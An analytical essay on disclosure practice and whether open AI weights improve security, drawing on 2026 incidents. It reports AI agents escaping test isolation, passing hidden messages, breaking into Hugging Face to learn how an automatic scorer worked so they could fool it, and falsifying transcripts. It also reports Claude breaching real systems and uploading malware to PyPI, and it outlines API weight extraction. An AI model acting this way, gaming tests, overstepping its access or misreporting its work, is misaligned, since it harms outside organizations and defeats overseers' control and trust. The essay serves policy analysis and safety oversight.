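The December findings belong in Swire's information-sharing box, since the details could greatly help both attackers and defenders. The companies tried to help defenders without helping attackers. They withheld the method, which would be very useful to an attacker, but defenders can adopt the new standards without knowing how the attack works. Because the companies also provided a real remedy, their secrecy isn't obscurity in Kerckhoffs's sense. The case also illustrates why he wanted the secret to be in the key, which a user can change in seconds, whereas replacing a flawed algorithm across the internet takes years.

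Still, the silence means that a hospital with 50 systems to upgrade can't tell which are most exposed. Official statements also left the urgency unclear. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the National Security Agency called the discoveries a significant threat in one notice, while three agencies said in a statement the same day that they found no immediate and widespread threat. Anderson had warned, in his paper on open and closed systems, that the US government liked to hear about some flaws first so that its agencies could exploit them for a while. No public evidence suggests that this happened in December, but outsiders can't check while the methods and dates of discovery are secret.

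Someone else may well find the same weaknesses eventually. The companies themselves pointed out that American labs are not the only ones doing such research. Withholding the method is easiest to defend as a way to gain time for the move to new standards. Once most important systems have moved, attackers will have much less use for the details, and Bellovin and Bush's case for publishing them will be much stronger.

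Graded disclosure is harder to apply to faults in AI models. Someone who finds a way past a closed model's filters can warn the developer and wait for a fix, if the developer welcomes the report. Hall and colleagues found that many companies' terms of service forbid or discourage the research needed to find such faults, and that companies had told some researchers to remove parts of their findings. With an open-weight model, waiting for a fix achieves less, because downloaded copies don't update themselves.

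## The dispute over whether publishing weights makes AI more secure

On July 24, 2026, technology companies published an open letter arguing that open-weight models can make AI more secure as well as cheaper and more widely available. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones, and the Trump administration was considering restrictions on Chinese models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among the signers. Google and OpenAI, which keep their best models closed, signed after initially holding back, but Anthropic did not sign.

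In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) suspects that business interests explain much of the dispute. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and companies such as Replit build products on others' models. Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with free ones. These interests are a reason to examine the arguments carefully, but they don't settle which side is right.

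### The letter's argument

The security case in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the version with the longest list of signers, has five premises:

1. Closed models can be breached or misused, and can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect.
2. If everyone depends on a few closed models, each of them is a single point of failure.
3. Anyone can examine an open-weight model, so many people can find its vulnerabilities and develop safeguards.
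4. Open-source software has shown that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity".
5. Attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability.

The signers conclude that governments should not prohibit open weights and that openness may be one of the most important paths to AI safety. They concede that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

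The first two premises show only that closed models have risks, so the signers have to rely on the other three to show that open models are safer. The third premise, about people studying a model, is easy to confuse with the fifth, about people using one. But a hospital that uses an open-weight model to defend its network may never look for faults in the model.

The Linux Foundation signed the letter and made the same case more fully three days later in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026). The paper adds that openness alone does not guarantee trust, and that the real choice is between "transparent and secure" and "opaque and unexamined". By that standard, a closed model that independent experts have studied thoroughly could be better than an open-weight model that nobody has examined.

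### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei answered on July 27 in a statement published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and agreed that they widen access, increase competition and give customers more control. He thought banning American businesses from using them would do little for security, because those likely to misuse a model are seldom legitimate American businesses.

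He disagreed with two of the security claims, that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access to a capability necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. A developer can't recall published weights, can't easily monitor their use, and has great difficulty keeping guardrails in place. His main example was that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine would take years even if everything went well.

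Amodei's "necessarily" overstates the letter's claim, since its signers wrote that transparency "can" be more secure. The two sides also agree on more than the publicity suggested. The signers want rigorous evaluation, and Amodei wants mandatory risk tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. They differ mainly on timing. The signers favour protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants the tests done before release. A developer can later correct a mistaken decision about a closed model, but by the time an open-weight model has caused demonstrated harm, nobody can withdraw its weights.

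### What has changed since 2023

The argument predates the letter. In October 2023, Mozilla published a joint statement on open AI models. Its signers accepted that such models could be abused but held that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. The same week, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights. The department's report, published in July 2024, found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

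CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, described the debate while the department was preparing that report. It found that many of the effects were so hard to measure that people tended to rely on their own priorities, such as innovation or national security. It also said the United States benefited from having most open AI development take place there or in allied countries.

That advantage has shrunk because China now produces the best open-weight models. The risks have also become easier to measure. In 2023, people argued about what future models might do, whereas current models have found thousands of real vulnerabilities. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the best open-weight models are about six months behind the best closed ones, which gives defenders time to prepare for each new ability. But six months may be too short, judging by how slowly maintainers have fixed the vulnerabilities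 that Anthropic's models found in open-source software.

### Failures that outsiders could not see

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of difficult hacking tasks. It meant to isolate the AI agents (copies of the models working on their own) from the internet and from each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents instead left each other messages in a shared software store, reached the internet through it, and broke into Hugging Face. An internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release did most of this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

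Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it on July 16. Its staff could tell from more than 17,000 recorded events that AI agents had carried out the attack, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that they did not know which model the agents used, or whether it was closed or open-weight. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. An OpenAI security alert on July 19 led its staff to the source of the attack, which the company made public on July 21.

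| Fact about the incident | What outsiders knew before OpenAI's disclosure |
| --- | --- |
| Someone had broken into Hugging Face | Known |
| AI agents had carried out the attack | Known from Hugging Face's logs |
| The agents were OpenAI's | Unknown |
| OpenAI's agents had first left such messages in May, during training | Unknown |
| The agents were trying to cheat on a test | Unknown |

Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them Claude had broken into the real systems of three organizations, starting in April. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed. Rigsby's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident* describes a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic later found in test sessions that its review had missed. Meta has also said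 that its models hacked real systems during tests.

In one of its attacks, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. PyPI's automatic defences removed the package. People outside Anthropic could have known that someone had uploaded malware, but they would have had little reason to suspect that it was part of a safety test.

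The letter's first premise is therefore correct, and the developers also missed these failures for days or months. But publishing the weights would not necessarily have exposed them. The failures happened during private training and testing, which open-weight developers also do before a release. In Anthropic's three cases, the test instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and nobody could have discovered that error from the weights.

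METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, has set out what independent investigators need to explain such an incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the ability to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. Publishing the weights would allow only the first of these, and in OpenAI's case would also have given everyone a model unusually good at breaking into other people's systems.

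Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded from the incidents that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret" and that every defender needs broad access to AI (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The incidents support the first claim well, but they are better evidence for making companies report failures than for making them publish weights.

### How closed models leak

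Closed weights can leak. In early 2023, Meta shared the first Llama model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted its weights online. In January 2024, an employee at a customer of the French company Mistral leaked a model that Mistral had given the customer for early use. In both cases, as with Kerckhoffs's code dictionary, too many people had a copy.

Stealing weights from a leading developer's servers should be harder, but the OpenAI incident suggests it may be possible. OpenAI's agents had gained administrator access to an internal research cluster before the company stopped them. According to Axios, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. The agents started inside OpenAI's network, whereas an outside thief would first have had to break in. OpenAI has since tightened access to its weights.

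Outsiders can also recover part of a model through its API. The last layer of a language model turns a list of *h* internal numbers into a score for each token in the vocabulary:

scores = *W* × internal numbers

A model may compute 50,000 scores from only 2,048 internal numbers, so every list of scores is a mixture of the same 2,048 patterns. Someone who collects enough lists can work out *h* and, in an equivalent form, the weights *W*. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues did this for two small OpenAI models for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder. It recovered only one of each model's many layers, so it did not produce a working copy of either model.

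Distillation, by contrast, copies a model's abilities without copying its weights. Amodei wrote that industrial-scale distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier but cannot make them equal. Other companies can therefore reproduce many of a model's skills even if its developer keeps the weights secret. The letter's signers also object to unlawful extraction from closed models, but want governments to leave ordinary distillation alone.

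These leaks show that secrecy is imperfect, not that it is useless. If a developer has a 5% chance each year of having its weights stolen, the chance of a theft within three years is about 14%, whereas publication would give everyone the weights on the first day. A thief also has reasons not to share them. But a government that can steal weights may be one of the most dangerous users, and a theft gives outside researchers no chance to study the model.

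### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

The best evidence for the letter's fifth premise comes from Hugging Face's response to the attack. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, which involved submitting real attack commands. The providers' filters blocked these requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would normally take days. Because they ran the model themselves, no stolen passwords left the company.

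The Linux Foundation slightly overstates its case when it claims that Hugging Face could analyse and repair the damage only because it had open models, since closed developers could offer approved security teams a less restricted version. But getting approval during an attack takes time, and some companies will never want to send such data to a supplier. A capable model that a company has already downloaded has an advantage in these cases. Hugging Face itself did not present its experience as an argument against safety measures.

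Open weights also have an advantage if access to closed models suddenly ends, which is the letter's point about single points of failure. In June 2026, the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic to temporarily withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Companies that relied on them had to find alternatives, whereas nobody could have switched off a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2.

Attackers can download the same model as defenders, so whether publishing weights improves security depends on how quickly each side can act. A company that finds a hole in its own software may be able to close it within days, in which case a model that helps both sides equally might favour the defender. Amodei's biological example is different because a vaccine takes far longer to produce and distribute than an attack might take to prepare. The right answer therefore probably depends on the capability, and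 an argument for publishing a model that is good at finding software bugs would not automatically apply to one that is good at virology.

Flaws in the weights raise a separate problem. A researcher who finds a way around an open-weight model's refusals and publishes it also tells attackers, and attackers can search for others on their own machines without anyone seeing. How much a repair helps depends on who the flaw hurts:

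- **The flaw hurts the person running the model.** For example, the model writes insecure code when a certain subject comes up. The user has every reason to install a corrected version.
- **The flaw helps the person running the model to hurt others.** For example, a certain phrasing gets the model to give forbidden advice. An attacker will keep the old copy deliberately, so no later version can take the ability away.

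Most flaws in open-source software hurt its users, and its good record comes largely from fixing them. People who run OpenSSL on their own servers, for example, gain nothing by keeping an old version with the Heartbleed bug. The fourth premise therefore applies fairly well to model flaws that hurt users, but poorly to misuse, where the user benefits from the flaw.

### What AI can learn from software security

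Hall and colleagues asked what AI developers can learn from security engineers' long experience of transparency. Security engineers invite people to attack their systems, accept unsolicited reports of flaws, and value published research on attacks. Companies once responded to such research with lawsuits and threats, and some still do, but many now pay for it. Hall and colleagues argue that a flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it, and that publication teaches other designers what to avoid.

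Supporters of publishing weights also see transparency as a way to build trust in technology that most people cannot evaluate or avoid. Most people don't know how encryption works, but they benefit when experts can examine it. When NIST runs a competition for a new encryption standard, candidates must publish their complete designs, and researchers try to break them before anyone depends on them. Model weights usually don't go through this kind of public testing before release, so outside researchers first get to study them at the same time as people who might misuse them.

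Anonymized data is a useful case study in the risks of publication. Companies used to remove names from datasets, such as Netflix users' film-viewing histories, and post them online. Researchers then showed that they could identify many of the people. Open research corrected a mistaken belief about anonymization, and organizations became more careful, but nobody could retrieve the data already published. Someone who thinks a model's safeguards will hold after release could make a similar mistake.

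Hall and colleagues identify several places where the parallel breaks down:

- **Training data.** Engineers can usually publish a program's design without the private data it handles. A model's behaviour comes from its training data, and people can sometimes extract parts of that data from the weights.
- **Reporting a flaw.** The finder of a software bug usually knows whom to tell. If a model reveals private text it has memorized, the finder might need to tell the developer, the owner of the text or the people it describes, and their interests may conflict.
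- **Competing goals.** Changes that protect privacy can make a model perform worse, and this may be harder to balance than the usual trade-off between privacy and speed in security.
- **Measures of success.** If developers publish the measure they use to train or judge a model, people may learn to satisfy the measure without achieving its purpose. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security, where publishing a sound design doesn't make it work less well.

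They also mention AI researcher Sam Marks's suggestion that biosecurity may be a better guide than software security, because vulnerabilities in AI and in biology are both hard to fix. This point matters more to the dispute than any of the four differences, because publishing a software flaw does the most good when somebody can repair it. A researcher who discovers how to make a virus deadlier can't fix the human immune system the way a developer patches software.

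The paper argues from history, so it can't show how much safer openness would make any particular model. It also concerns transparency in general. Hall and colleagues say their principles do not require disclosing every detail, so a developer could follow much of their advice by publishing its test methods, welcoming reports and letting auditors in, while keeping the weights closed.

### How much outside testers can see now

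*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors get deep access to closed developers' confidential information and publish conclusions that others can rely on, much as financial auditors do. The paper defines four levels of assurance, from the first, where auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, to the fourth, where they could rule out significant deception by the company. It placed the best practice of January 2026 at the first level, recommended that leading developers reach the second soon, and judged the top two not yet feasible. Most outside assessments still relied on public information and products.

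A few groups have since had much more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models, read the models' full reasoning, and see confidential information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start operating on a small scale without human knowledge. It published this conclusion in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. METR did not predict that attack, but its access let it identify the general danger without anyone publishing weights.

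After the attack, OpenAI invited two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, took no payment, and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their account. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's planned repairs.

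Even this short visit improved the public account. According to early reports, the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal test answers, but the investigators found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined, though only on a small scale. Outside investigators therefore need a way to check the records as well as permission to read them.

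METR could run the models and read their reasoning, but it did not have full white-box access, which would have let it experiment on the weights. Deeper access would probably help, as Anthropic's hidden-objective experiment suggested.

Google has tried a more limited arrangement. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes running a Gemini model inside a protected part of a computer, where the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the evaluators' questions. This stops a developer from training on the questions, but the evaluators still see only inputs and outputs. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that the pilot produced no published safety score and that evaluators still had to trust Google for part of the system.

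Every additional tester also gives attackers another target. In March 2026, someone stole a key from METR through a researcher's badly secured web application and used about $600,000 worth of access to public models over three weeks. METR (2026) reports that in May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed its systems and tried to deceive its staff. METR believes that the attackers did not reach sensitive information in either case. Anthropic's incidents began in the test environment of an outside partner, Irregular. Auditors who received weights would need security nearly as strong as the developer's, which would limit how many auditors could receive them.

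### Government tests, bounties and legal protection

Government testers could examine a model before release without giving its weights to the public. OpenAI worked closely with the US government before it released GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and by late July the administration was finishing a voluntary framework for such reviews. According to Forlini, it was still unclear how the administration would enforce the framework.

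An open-weight model needs a harder test than a closed one, because users can fine-tune it. Testers should measure what it can do after a determined person has tried to remove its refusals, and allow for better removal methods in the future. Amodei wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective, with even the Chinese government taking part, since an American review can't stop a company elsewhere from publishing its weights.

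Bug bounties, which are payments for reporting flaws, bring in people a developer would never have thought to hire. METR benefited from one in May. A public tool on its website had a bug that could have exposed unpublished test data, including some sensitive material that METR had put there by mistake. The attackers had probed the tool without finding the bug, but an independent researcher found it and told METR, which took the tool offline and paid a reward.

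Developers often do not welcome researchers who study their closed models. Hall and colleagues note that the rules of some bounty programmes forbid the research needed to find flaws. Brundage and colleagues propose legal safe harbours for people who test models in good faith and follow established practices, without excusing everyone from liability for harm. A developer cannot stop someone from studying downloaded weights by closing their account. A safe harbour could give people who study closed models some of the same freedom, but they would still see only what the developer's service shows them.
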